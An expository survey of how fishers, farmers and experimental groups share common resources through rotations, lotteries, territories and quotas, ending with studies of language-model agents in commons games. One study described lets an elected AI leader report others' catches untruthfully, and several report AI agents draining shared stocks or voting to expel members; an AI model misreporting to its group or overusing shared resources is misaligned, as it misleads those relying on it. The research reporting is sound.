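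The fishers space the listed sites so that a net at one doesn't block fish from reaching the next. They can divide the coast by place, but only into pieces large enough for a net to work properly.

The lottery settles who starts where, which would otherwise be hard to agree on because everyone wants the best site and nobody has a special claim to it. The boats then move each day, so they share the good and poor sites evenly. *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (2025), a case file in Arizona State University's SES Library, records 34 sites and 37 boats in 1983. Three boats therefore drew blanks, and their crews could mend nets or fish with longlines until they rotated in. If the blanks were part of the cycle, each boat fished every site once in 37 days and sat out the other three days.

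The boats change direction because the fish migrate west from September to January and then come back. A boat travelling against the migration keeps meeting new fish, whereas one travelling with it might stay beside the same shoal for days.

Why not draw lots once and let each boat keep its site all season? Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, analyses two crews choosing between a good site worth $v_1$ and a poorer one worth $v_2$. If both choose the good site, each gets $rv_1$. The number r measures how well the site keeps its value when two crews use it, just as s did for the mooring. The loser of a lottery has no reason to crowd the winner if

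$$r v_1 \le v_2.$$

Suppose r is 1/2 and the sites are worth 8 and 6. The lottery needs no enforcement, because the loser gets 6 by accepting the poorer site and only 4 by joining the winner at the better one. The crews average 7 each, compared with about 5.1 in the equilibrium where they choose independently at random. But if the better site is worth 14, the loser can get 7 by crowding, which is more than the 6 from the poorer site, and is tempted to cheat.

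Suppose the winner catches an intruder with probability p and sends it home with nothing. Accepting the poorer site is then at least as good when

$$(1-p)\,r v_1 \le v_2.$$

With sites worth 14 and 6, p has to be at least 1/7, or about 14 per cent. At Alanya, p was close to 100 per cent, and the fishers didn't have to spend anything on patrols. A crew whose turn it was at one of the best sites was sure to arrive early and find any intruder. Other crews would back it up because they wanted the same protection when their own turns came. Ostrom reports that violations were few and that the fishers dealt with them easily at the local coffeehouse.

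Rotation also makes cheating less attractive because a boat that took over the best site for the season would wrong a different crew every day, rather than the one crew it would wrong if sites were fixed, and it might later need those crews' help in an emergency. Kaivanto also notes that rotation evens out catches without pooling them, so a crew that works hard and looks after its nets keeps what it catches.

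Crews with heavy traps can't move them every day, so they need other ways to share the good sites fairly. In Newfoundland, villages held one draw for the best cod-trap sites and another for the next best. Each eel fisher on France's Mediterranean coast gets two sites, and whoever chooses first in the first round chooses last in the second.

Alanya's rules ended a contest over fishing sites but didn't limit how many fish anyone caught, so they wouldn't have protected the stock if the fleet had been taking too much. Tourism seems to have ended the system. According to Kaivanto, it had completely displaced fishing in Alanya by 2005.

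### Turns along a canal

Farmers around Valencia, Spain, have long taken turns, in a fixed order, using water from shared irrigation canals. When the water arrives, a farmer may take what the crops need, but a farmer who isn't ready has to wait for the next round. This system divides the water by time without fixing how much each farmer gets.

As at Alanya, under the schedule, people with a reason to watch are already in the right place and don't need to make a special trip to check. The next farmer in line is waiting for the water and will notice if the farmer using it runs over time, while the farmer using it will notice if the next one starts early.

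But farmers can't move their fields from place to place, so those near the head of a canal always get water before those near the tail. Blomquist and colleagues report that farmers near the head often take more than they need unless the system is well organised. Planners of the Jamua irrigation project in India expected farmers to help dig channels from the main canal, but those beside the canal had little reason to help, since the channels would carry water across their land to other farmers' fields. A study of ten watercourses in Pakistan found better maintenance where powerful farmers had land near the tail, or near the tail and middle, because they needed the water to get that far.

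The amount of water also affects whether farmers cooperate. They gain little by organising turns when water is plentiful, and organising won't help when there is almost none. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that farmers cooperate most when water is moderately scarce, although scarcity also makes cheating more tempting. Local tanks can help by storing water until farmers need it.

Some farmers also have to coordinate their planting dates. In Bali, village calendars can differ on which month it is, so farming communities meet at a water temple each year to settle when to plant. Kaivanto compares the gathering to a shared random signal, like a coin toss between two boats at a mooring.

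### Dividing the catch into quotas

A government can divide a fishery's catch among fishers. Under *individual transferable quotas*, officials set a total catch for the year, and each quota holder may take a fixed share of it or sell that share. A 2 per cent share allows a catch of 200 tons when the total is 10,000 tons and 300 tons when the total is 15,000. Holders therefore benefit when the stock recovers. They also don't need to race one another for fish, as they would if the whole fleet shared a single limit.

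Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, compared 121 fisheries that had adopted such quotas by 2003 with the other fisheries in a database of 11,135. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below 10 per cent of its highest recorded catch. By that measure, about 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, but the rate among quota fisheries was about half that of the others.

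Costello and colleagues found that the fisheries that later adopted quotas had been heading towards collapse at a similar rate to the rest, which suggests that quotas did not simply go to healthier fisheries. They also matched quota fisheries with others in the same ecosystem or with related species. The share of collapsed fisheries rose by about half a percentage point a year without quotas, and each additional year under quotas roughly cancelled that rise.

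This is stronger evidence than any single case, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the catch. Quota fisheries also had a scientifically set limit on the total catch, which many of the others may have lacked. Timothy Essington's 2010 study of North American fisheries found that catch shares mainly reduced year-to-year variation, rather than consistently improving average conditions such as stock size.

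Quotas can also increase inequality. If officials base the first shares on past catches, the biggest operators start with the most, and trading lets them buy more. Gísli Pálsson and Agnar Helgason (1995) found that large companies had accumulated much of Iceland's cod quota, and that people who had to rent quota from them compared the arrangement to feudalism. Tradable quotas can thus leave fewer people with the right to fish, even when they protect the stock. In Alanya, the rules gave each boat an equal chance and fishers couldn't buy a better place in the rotation, but the rules didn't protect the stock.

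### Why communities rarely divide fish by quantity

Blomquist and colleagues studied 37 groups of fishers at 24 inshore grounds around the world. Of the 34 groups known to have had problems sharing their grounds, 27 had made rules. All 27 had rules about where to fish, often combined with turns or time slots. None of them limited how much anyone could catch, even though a catch of fish is easy to divide.

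Blomquist and colleagues attribute this to the mobility of fish. Fishers know their grounds well and can see when two nets tangle. They find it much harder to tell whether overfishing, the weather or another fleet caused a poor season. And any fish they spare may swim into somebody else's net. Of the 17 groups that had problems deciding who got the best spots, 13 solved them. Four groups banned catching small fish, and in two of those the supply declined anyway.

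Groundwater hardly moves, and users can leave it in the ground until they need it. In six of the seven basins that Blomquist and colleagues studied in southern California, users had rights to pump specific quantities. Total pumping in the Raymond Basin was capped at the basin's estimated safe annual yield. Some later agreements gave each user a share of a total that changed from year to year, and users in all six basins could carry over unused rights. The seventh basin, Orange County, taxed pumping instead of capping it.

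The published version of this research, Schlager, Blomquist and Tang's *Mobile flows, storage, and self-organized institutions for governing common-pool resources* (1994), keeps mobility and storage as its two main features. Governments do impose quotas on moving fish, so these features alone don't determine the rule. But a government may be able to estimate a whole stock and control every fleet that uses it, which a village can't. Dividing by quantity therefore requires both divisible units and someone who can measure the supply and control the total taken. Without that control, users who hold back merely leave more for others.

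### When territory is worth defending

Rules about place also depend on whether an area is worth defending. In 1978, the anthropologists Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith applied the idea of *economic defendability* to human societies. They argued that people defend a territory when the benefits of exclusive use outweigh the drawbacks of defending it, which is most likely when food is dense and predictable. The Owens Valley Paiute, in what is now California, had dependable food and held village territories, while the Western Shoshone, whose food was sparse and unpredictable, did not.

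Suppose exclusive use of a fishing ground is worth 100 to a village and sharing it is worth 60. The village gains from defending the ground only if defence uses up less than 40. Predictability matters because guarding takes effort even when there is nothing to defend. If rain turns one of five pastures green each year and nobody knows which, a group that guards a single pasture does the work every year but benefits, on average, in only one year out of five.

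Very abundant food may not be worth defending either, because the owners would not miss what intruders take. More food can therefore make defence more or less worthwhile, depending on how much there was to begin with. This might help explain why agents in TerraLingua fought most when food was plentiful, while agents in Gathering fought most when apples were scarce.

A resource can also become harder to defend without changing itself. After 1920, motors let lobster crews from Maine's inland bays reach the open water that other harbours had claimed. The harbour crews cut the intruders' traps at first, but Schlager and Ostrom report that the crews were unwilling to fight a full-scale lobster war, and the boundaries gradually weakened. Crews further north, where the coast has fewer bays, were better at keeping their boundaries. Motors made the claimed waters harder to defend, much as extra entrances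 did on the harvest maps.

### How property rules spread, and which ones survive

If outsiders take the fish a group leaves uncaught, the group won't prosper, and other groups have no reason to copy its restraint. Jeffrey Andrews and colleagues (2024) modelled groups that compete for resources and imitate successful neighbours. They found that rules limiting a group's own use could spread only after groups had established rules about access. Members could seize the harvests of rule-breakers, which gave individuals a reason to enforce the rules.

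Valença fits this model, since its rules about use lasted only until outsiders became interested in the estuary. But researchers are more likely to find and write about arrangements that lasted. Ostrom says her cases are "in no sense" a random sample, and the National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) notes that the evidence comes chiefly from case studies of successful management. If a thousand harbours had tried a lottery and ten still used one when researchers arrived, studying those ten would show that lotteries can last, but not that they usually do.

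Some failures are on record. For example, seven of the 34 groups with problems in Blomquist and colleagues' study had made no rules. But even these groups come from places that researchers chose to study. Laboratory experimenters can reduce this selection problem by forming the groups themselves.

The selection also makes it unfair to compare Alanya with an average group of learning agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues averaged the scores of all the groups they trained to race for honey, including those that never learned to take turns. A fairer comparison would include every harbour that faced Alanya's problem, but nobody knows in how many of them fishers still fight over the best spots.

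### What the fishers had that independent learners lack

In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom describes a standard economic theory in which resource users act independently and don't communicate. This closely matches how independent learners behave. Fishers can talk, which makes it much easier to agree on an order, because they can meet and choose just one of the vast number of possible rotations for 37 boats.

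A crew at Alanya that saw an intruder could also confront him and call on the rest of the harbour for support. The honey-jar agents that remembered the last winner could in principle tell when an agent took two turns in a row, but their only way to punish this was to race for the jar again.

Ostrom found that long-lasting communities tend to use *graduated penalties*, which start small and increase for serious or repeated offences. The SES Library case file lists social pressure, threats of violence and exclusion from future lotteries among the penalties at Alanya. In the harvest game, by contrast, a tagged agent gets the same time-out whether it has stripped a whole patch or done nothing wrong. A mild first response is useful because people make mistakes, and permanent retaliation for a single slip would soon end turn-taking, as it would for the two boats at the mooring.

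Finally, fishers inherit rules, whereas most of the learning agents started from random behaviour. Alanya's fishers took more than a decade of trial and error to develop their system, even with regular meetings at the coffeehouse. Newcomers could learn the names and locations of the sites as hired crew, or from family and friends, without working out the rotation themselves.

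## Experiments in which people choose between sharing, turns and territories

Alanya's fishers could talk, watch one another and learn rules from older crews, so their success doesn't show which of these mattered most. Experimenters can partly separate these factors by giving volunteers a shared resource and controlling whether the volunteers can talk, punish or vote on rules.

### Five people in a field of tokens

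*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) describes a game much like the open harvest map. Five people moved avatars around a 29-by-29 grid and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. Tokens regrew at a rate that depended on how densely they covered the field. In a four-minute period, a group that grabbed everything at once would get only slightly more than the 210 tokens on the field at the start, while one that kept the field half full until near the end could expect about 665.

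The 165 participants formed 33 groups, and each group played six periods. In three of these, participants could neither talk nor punish. In the other three, they could exchange text messages before the period, pay one token to take two from another player, or do both. Some groups played the restricted periods first and others last.

Groups that started out unable to talk to or punish each other emptied the field in about 90 seconds, and even faster in the second and third periods. Practice therefore made the problem worse, as it did for the twelve apple-harvesting agents before they learned to use tagging.

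Talking helped at once, adding an estimated 92 tokens per period to a baseline of a little under 300. Many groups agreed not to harvest for a set time so that the field could fill up. When the experimenters later removed the chat, groups that had talked without being able to punish kept most of their gains.

Punishment alone didn't raise the harvest. A player who lost two tokens couldn't tell whether the fine was for harvesting too fast, taking too much or being in the wrong place. Fined players harvested much like everyone else unless their group could chat, in which case they slowed down. But groups that had used both fines and chat collected less once they lost both, and Janssen, Holahan and colleagues suspect that the fines had weakened the agreements.

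This seems to contradict the harvest game, where tagging saved the apples without any communication. The difference is probably that a tagged agent can't eat for a while, whether or not it understands why, while a fined player can keep harvesting. A fine works only if it changes what the player wants to do next, so the player has to know what it was for.

Janssen and Ostrom (2008) used a similar field in *TURFS in the lab*, named after territorial use rights in fisheries, and let some groups talk face to face. Those groups divided the field into areas and agreed on ways to slow the harvest, while groups that couldn't talk used up the resource quickly. Participants who had played an earlier game with private plots tended to recreate the plots. Participants without that experience needed an extra round to manage the field equally well, but they invented a wider variety of rules.

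People will also pay for territories. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008), participants could invest in turning an open field into private property, and half of them did. Groups that had played a round with private property made different decisions when the field was open again.

### Villagers vote on turns, lots and quotas

In *Breaking the elected rules in a field experiment on forestry resources*, Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues (2013) let participants choose from three rules, whereas the groups in the token field could invent any rule. The participants were people in three Colombian and three Thai villages and students in Bogotá and Bangkok.

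Each group of five started with a forest of 100 trees. In each of ten rounds, a player could cut up to five trees, and one new tree grew for every ten left standing. If everyone cut as much as possible, the forest would be gone in five rounds and the group would have 115 trees. The best plan would yield 165. The players couldn't talk, and the groups averaged about 125 trees.

They then voted on a rule for ten more rounds with a fresh forest:

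- Under rotation, two players could cut in each round, following a fixed schedule.
- Under the lottery, the experimenters drew two players at random each round.
- Under the quota, everyone could cut up to two trees every round.

An inspector came whenever a die showed six. Anyone caught breaking the rule had to give back that round's harvest plus three tokens, each worth as much as a tree.

Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues (2012), in *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas*, held a similar vote about canal water in the same villages and cities. In this game, rotation and the lottery changed the order in which players drew water, and the quota gave each player a fifth of it. The votes came out almost the same way:

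| Rule chosen | Forest groups | Irrigation groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 21 | 22 |
| Quota | 6 | 7 |
| Lottery | 5 | 3 |

About two-thirds of the groups chose rotation, even though trees are easy to divide and all three forest rules give each player the same number of trees on average. The earlier example of a doubling stock seemed to favor the quota, because taking turns only made harvesters wait.

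People seem to have liked rotation because they knew when their turn would come. Some may also have voted for it because it was easier to exploit than the quota. Under rotation, a player who cut five trees out of turn gained 5 and risked an expected penalty of only 8/6, or about 1.3. Under the quota, the risk was the same but the gain was 3. This difference can't fully explain rotation's popularity, because the lottery offered the same incentive to cheat as rotation and got few votes.

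Colombian villagers broke the rule in 70 to 83 per cent of cases where it forbade them to harvest, and the other participants did so in 43 to 65 per cent. Even so, the average size of the forest rose from 35 trees in the first ten rounds to 50 in the second ten. Every group got a rule after the vote, so some of this improvement could have come from practice.

Group earnings fell from 125 to 113 after penalties, but this is only weak evidence against the rules. A group that obeyed any of them perfectly would have cut ten trees a round, or 100 in all, and trees still standing at the end earned nothing. The groups had an average of 17 trees left, compared with 4 the first time. Those trees would be worth more to a village that expected to use its forest for another fifty years.

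Among villagers who had chosen rotation, those who trusted their neighbours more were less likely to break the rule in Thailand but more likely to break it in Colombia. When the researchers returned a year later, Colombian villagers said they saw the rules as coming from outsiders, despite the vote. Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues suggest that these villagers trusted one another not to object to rule-breaking. This explanation fits the interviews, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result.

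Local habits may matter in Thailand too. The fishing village had the most rule-breaking of the Thai sites, and people there expected their neighbours to take the maximum and leave nothing. The researchers had also studied that village with a fishery game, and *Context matters to explain field experiments* (Castillo, Bousquet and colleagues, 2011) combined the game with interviews and role play.

### Why rotation failed on the canal

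In the irrigation game, players also had to produce the water. Each received ten tokens per round and decided how many to put towards upkeep. The total determined the supply: nothing for 10 tokens or fewer, 40 units for 21 to 25, and 95 units for 41 to 45. Player A then took as much water as they wanted, B took from what was left, and so on down to E.

Purely selfish players would invest nothing and keep their 50 tokens. The best possible total was 104. In the first ten rounds, the groups averaged 72, because upstream players usually left enough water to keep the others investing. Groups invested about 22.6 tokens in the round after A took a fifth of the water or less, and 17.7 in the round after A took half or more.

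Average earnings per player dropped from 14.4 to 13.3 after the vote, and rotation caused most of the drop. When players were first in line, they invested more and then took most of the water. Those further down the line had less reason to contribute and could expect their own turn at the front later.

This was especially harmful because the upkeep needed several contributors at once. If only the first player contributed, no water would flow, even if that player put in all ten tokens. Rotation gave everyone a fair share of the best position over ten rounds, but in any one round it left four people with a weaker interest in the canal. The Valencian farmers' rotation avoids part of this problem because the next farmer in line can watch the one using the water, whereas players in the experiment saw only totals.

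The other rules seem to have done better. Inequality fell over time under both the quota and the random order, and under the random order nobody could plan investments around a good turn. But only three groups chose the random order, and groups that vote for different rules may differ in other ways.

In *From position to payoff*, Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues (2026) imposed the rules instead of putting them to a vote. Sixty rice farmers in northern Bangladesh played a similar game in groups of five, without talking. They drew water one after another with no limit for ten rounds, then played ten rounds with quotas based on their crops and ten with rotation, audits and penalties.

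Each place further back in the line reduced a farmer's water by about 2.1 units and earnings by about 2 tokens. Quotas stopped farmers from taking too much but didn't eliminate shortages at the end of the line. After a sudden scarcity, losses kept growing in the rounds with no limit. Farmers recovered sooner under quotas, and their earnings stabilised under rotation with audits. The experiment can't isolate the effect of rotation, because farmers met the rules in a fixed order and rotation always came with audits. Zaman and colleagues found little sign that farmers learned from one round to the next under the same rule.

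### When the prize is worth more to one person

Under a rotation, who gets the prize doesn't depend on how much each person wants it that day. Kaplan and Ruffle (2011), in *Which Way to Cooperate*, tested whether people would take this into account. In each of 80 rounds, both members of a pair drew a private number from 1 to 5 and chose to enter or stay out. A player who entered alone earned their number, and a player who stayed out earned nothing. If both entered, each earned a third of their own number. This is the mooring game with s = 1/3 and a prize whose value changes each round.

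Entering always pays more in a single round, but a pair that always enters earns only 2 points per round between them. The two players can do better in two ways. If they alternate, they average 3 points. If each enters only on a 3, 4 or 5, they average 2.88:

$$2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \times 4 \;+\; 0.6^2 \times \frac{2 \times 4}{3} = 2.88$$

The first term covers rounds in which only one player enters, with an average number of 4, and the second covers rounds in which both enter. A pair that could see both numbers and always let the player with the higher number enter would average 3.8.

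The players couldn't talk. In one version, they learned each other's numbers after every round, and the strategy of entering on 3 or more best described 39 of the 62 participants. Only one pair alternated, starting in round 33. In a second version, players never learned each other's numbers, and this cutoff was again the most common strategy.

Kaplan and Ruffle then added 100 to every number, making the prize worth between 101 and 105. Now at least 95 per cent of those who cooperated took turns. Alternating was no easier to coordinate than before, so difficulty can't explain why people had avoided it in the first game. The benefit had changed, because alternating now earns a pair 103 points per round, while the best cutoff earns only about 77. With a cutoff, the players get in each other's way, and the prize values differ too little to make up for it.

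So people may leave an indivisible prize to whoever wants it more if its value varies a lot, and take turns if it's worth about the same each time. The jar of honey that learning agents raced for was always worth 100, so its value gave them no reason to prefer another arrangement to taking turns.

A player can also start using a cutoff, staying out on low numbers, without settling who goes first, and the partner can do the same. But a partner who never sees the player's numbers can't easily tell whether the player is cheating or has had a run of high numbers.

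### Who owns a harpooned whale

First possession is another way to settle who gets a prize, but people have to agree on what counts as possession. Whalers, for example, used two different rules. British crews off Greenland hunted right whales, which are slow and fairly docile, and a boat owned a whale only while the whale was attached to it. American crews hunted sperm whales, which could drag an attached boat under. Under their rule, a whale belonged to the first boat to harpoon it, attached or not, as long as that boat kept up the chase. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson argued that each rule suited the species being hunted.

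Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012), in *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, tried to reproduce this with 144 students. The students, first in pairs and then in groups of six, used lines to catch moving circles that represented whales and were worth a dollar each. A first strike landed a "right whale" 75 per cent of the time and a "sperm whale", which moved 50 per cent faster, only 25 per cent of the time. Students could pay twice as much for coloured lines, which marked a circle even if it got away, so that others could recognise an earlier claim.

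If two students landed the same circle, each got 25 cents and the remaining 50 cents were lost, the same payoff as in the mooring game at s = 0.25. In the 90 seconds after each hunt, students could chat and give one another money or circles.

The two kinds of prey weren't enough to produce two rules. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the members of a group also have to be "civil minded", or disposed to restrain themselves towards one another. An experimenter can assign the speed of a circle but not people's civility, so this conclusion is less secure than the finding that prey alone didn't determine the rule. The students also had only 26 three-minute periods to work out rules that whalers had settled over many seasons at sea.

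### People and learning agents compared

People don't have a general preference for territories or turns. In the token field, groups that could talk divided the field by area or agreed on when to start. Villagers chose turns, but they couldn't vote for territories. Pairs whose prize had a steady value took turns. Learning agents have also produced both patterns, but usually with more help from the designer. The lone tagger held a territory because only it had a weapon. The fishing boats used a shared counter to take turns, and the agents that rotated the cleaning were rewarded for matching one another's contributions.

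Without such help, pairs of learners racing for an indivisible prize tended towards a monopoly. In *Chimpanzees monopolize and children take turns in a limited resource problem*, Knofe and colleagues (2019) found that pairs of chimpanzees did the same, whereas pairs of children took turns.

Whether people need to talk depends partly on the size of the group. Kaplan and Ruffle's pairs learned to alternate without talking, and so did most pairs of drivers who shared a freeway. Groups of five in the token field failed until they could talk. A larger group has more possible rotations to choose from, and a group that shares a field must also decide how much to take. People can settle all of this by chatting for a couple of minutes, whereas independent learners have to settle it through their actions.

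People also learn to coordinate far faster than learning agents. The token groups improved in the first four-minute period after they began to chat. Pairs in the coffee-shop game needed about 25 rounds to coordinate, whereas Q-learners trained for thousands of episodes on a version of the same game.

These figures exaggerate the difference in learning speed, because the people had a lifetime of practice at queuing and taking turns. The participants who recreated private plots in the token field had learned the idea in a single earlier experiment. A fairer count of a person's training would include childhood, but nobody knows how to convert childhood experience into training episodes.

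People follow some of these conventions even when the game gives them no reason to. In the irrigation experiment, player E drew water last, so whatever E left went to waste. Students in that position took all the water that reached them, but villagers left 27 per cent, although they were getting less from the canal than they put in. Several villagers said afterwards that one shouldn't take all the remaining water.

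## Language-model agents in the same contests

The villagers who left water in the canal were following a custom from outside the experiment. Agents built on large language models also bring in outside customs, because the models learned from text that people wrote. A Q-learner in a new fishery starts by acting at random, but a language model can read the rules in plain English and has already been trained on many accounts of quotas, queues and overfished lakes.

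Language-model agents can also talk to one another, but they usually don't learn from rewards while they play. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a harness, the program that writes the model's prompts, keeps its records and carries out its choices. In the experiments below, the model stays the same from round to round, so an agent adapts only through the information in its prompt about earlier rounds. If the harness leaves out who had the mooring last night, the agent can't determine whose turn it is.

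Training on human text also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, worry that models in a familiar game may recall a cooperative strategy instead of working one out. They built a fishery where agents aren't told how their payoffs arise, so they have to infer it from what happens to them and to others.

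### A shared lake with and without a leader

Much of the work on divisible stocks builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. In its fishing version, each agent privately decides how much to catch, and then the group discusses what happened. In the standard setting, the remaining fish double before the next round, up to a limit of 100, so the group can catch 50 every round indefinitely. This is a larger version of the doubling stock described earlier.

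Most groups of the models available in 2024 emptied the lake of fish, although the larger commercial models did better. Gupta and colleagues write that groups also did better when the prompt explained what would happen if everyone caught more than a certain amount.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections. In each cycle, four candidates each propose a harvest plan and the other agents vote. The winner's plan is only advice, but only the winner sees what everyone caught, and the winner reports it to the group, truthfully or not. The table gives averages for groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest.

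| Leadership | Total catch | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Same prosocial leader throughout | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Same competitive leader throughout | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elections caught 55 per cent more than leaderless groups and lasted more than twice as long. Leaderless groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents emptied the lake in the first cycle every time, while those with elections lasted 5.6 cycles on average.

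Some of the gain from elections may come from having restrained members in the group rather than from voting. Leaderless groups consisted entirely of neutral agents, while groups with elections included candidates who also fished and had assigned personalities, from altruistic to competitive. With GPT-4o and honest reporting, altruistic and prosocial candidates caught fewer than 5 fish per cycle, when an equal share of the sustainable catch was 6.25.

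Groups with a permanent prosocial leader also did better on average than groups that held elections. Elections probably help because voters rarely choose competitive candidates, who make the worst leaders.

### Laws for a lake that can't feed everyone

Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) replaces advice with binding rules. Five agents write laws as short Python programs, preview each law's effects, and vote. Laws that pass run automatically every round and can cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each agent needs seven fish per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover them.

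Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen 3.5 122B and Mistral Large 3, with five runs per model per condition. The table shows how many of the 40 runs in each condition lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Lake | Sustainable catch by the end (35 needed) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declining | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
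| Failing | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Even the gain on the abundant lake isn't statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The failing lake turns a divisible resource into something closer to an indivisible one, because it can sustain only four of the five agents. It can supply 28 fish per round, which is exactly four rations of seven. If all five agents shared the fish equally, each would get 5.6 and eventually starve. Taking turns going hungry wouldn't save them either, because each missed ration comes out of savings that the lake can't replace.

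The agents often proposed expelling someone but rarely agreed to it. In 17 per cent of proposed laws, the preview named the victim, and fewer than 2 per cent of these laws passed. Rehm then put a single removal law to a series of test votes. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named an agent it would remove at once, but 55 per cent of the time when the removal would come later.

A shared treasury that started with 100 units raised group survival on the failing lake from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and ten of the 40 groups kept all five members. Letting the models reason for longer also raised survival to 27.5 per cent, but all eleven of those groups survived by removing a member.

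### An energy reserve without discussion

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that couldn't talk. Four copies of the same model each run a household that draws on a shared energy reserve at night. If they ask for more than the reserve holds, each gets the same fraction of its request, so the energy is perfectly divisible. The reserve refills fastest when half full and not at all when empty.

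The households together need 11 kilowatt-hours per round from the reserve. The experimenters changed only how fast it refilled. GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept the reserve healthy when it could refill by 11 kilowatt-hours or more per round. When it could refill by at most 9.2, they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, usually well before the end of the 24 rounds.

The first result isn't much evidence of restraint, because the households could meet all their needs without harming the reserve. The second is more informative, because the shortfall was less than half a kilowatt-hour per household, and each household could have switched off some flexible demand or contributed part of its daytime surplus.

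Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely selfish households would preserve the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95 and drain it with one of 0.90. The language-model groups drained it about as badly as selfish households with discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92. A poor grasp of how the reserve refills could produce the same pattern, so this result doesn't show that the models put little weight on the future.

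More reasoning helped only Gemini, whose average shortfall below the reserve's most productive level fell from 46 to 10 per cent. GPT and Grok showed no significant change.

### Groups of hundreds

Calling a language model for every decision gets expensive in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking each model to describe a strategy once and then write it as a program. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote some programs to serve the group and others to serve themselves.

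In the commons game, each of n agents takes either 1/(2n) or 1/n of the stock in every round. If everyone takes the smaller amount, half remains and the stock regrows to its full size. If everyone takes the larger amount, nothing is left and the stock never recovers.

As with the doubling stock, greed is more tempting in a larger group. When the stock is full, one greedy agent lowers the next round's stock by about 16 per cent in a group of four, but by less than 1 per cent in a group of 64. In both groups, it takes twice as much as anyone else.

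Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher earnings. Commons groups of four ended up 91 per cent of the way from the worst possible total to the best, and groups of 64 ended up 15 per cent of the way. By chance, some small groups contain only restrained agents, who then earn enough for others to copy them. Groups of 64 rarely have this makeup.

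Group size alone didn't prevent cooperation. When every agent used a program written to serve the group, Claude's and GPT's programs did well even in groups of 256. Gemini's did well in groups of four but reached only about half of the possible welfare in groups of 64.

### Requests for a whole unit

In Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), agents can't ask for part of a unit. In the main comparison, four agents each decide whether to request one unit from a system that can serve two. If no more than two ask, those who ask win. If three or four ask, the system overloads and those who stay out win. Each winner gains 1 point and each loser loses 1 point. The agents can't talk, but they see how many asked in recent rounds. They could avoid every overload by splitting into two pairs that take turns asking.

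Groups of smaller models (GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash) overloaded the system in 53.8 per cent of rounds, and groups of larger ones (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did so in 72.5 per cent. Both did worse than random choice, as agents did in the honey-jar race. Four agents tossing fair coins would overload the system in 31.25 per cent of rounds.

However, coin-tossing is a demanding standard for agents instructed to maximise their own points. If the other three toss coins, an agent that always asks wins half the time, while one that always stays out wins only one round in eight. If all four choose at random, with the one probability at which asking and staying out win equally often, they ask about 65 per cent of the time and overload the system in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as selfish players choosing this way, and the larger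 ones did worse.

The scoring can also keep an overload going. If the same three agents ask in every round, all three lose, but none gains by dropping out alone, because the system would then serve the other two, and an agent that stays out loses whenever there is no overload.

The finding about model size is shaky. Mori and Johnson note that their runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the experimenters added randomness. They also classified 19 of the 20 agents from a set of large-model runs as seldom contributing to overloads, which is hard to reconcile with an overload rate of 72.5 per cent.

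Personality alone had a large effect. When three agents using larger models competed for one unit, groups of cautious agents overloaded the system in 25 per cent of rounds, and groups of optimists in 89 per cent. But caution can leave agents waiting a long time when every agent wants a regular supply. Across all the experiments, a quarter of the agents asked so rarely that their longest wait for a unit averaged more than 70 rounds.

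### Matching a partner who takes turns

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) made turn-taking much easier for GPT-4 by pairing it with a partner that already alternated. They used the battle of the sexes, in which one player prefers the ballet and the other prefers the football. A player gets 10 points if both choose its favourite, 7 if both choose its partner's, and nothing if they choose differently.

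GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds, so it matched its partner only half the time and scored 50 points. Following its partner's alternating choices would have earned it 85. Changing the wording, labels and payoffs didn't make it alternate.

When the experimenters asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, however, its predictions were correct from the fifth round onwards. When they had it predict before choosing its own move, it also began to alternate from the fifth round. In a further experiment with 195 people, GPT-4 coordinated better with its human partners when it predicted their moves first, and the people scored higher.

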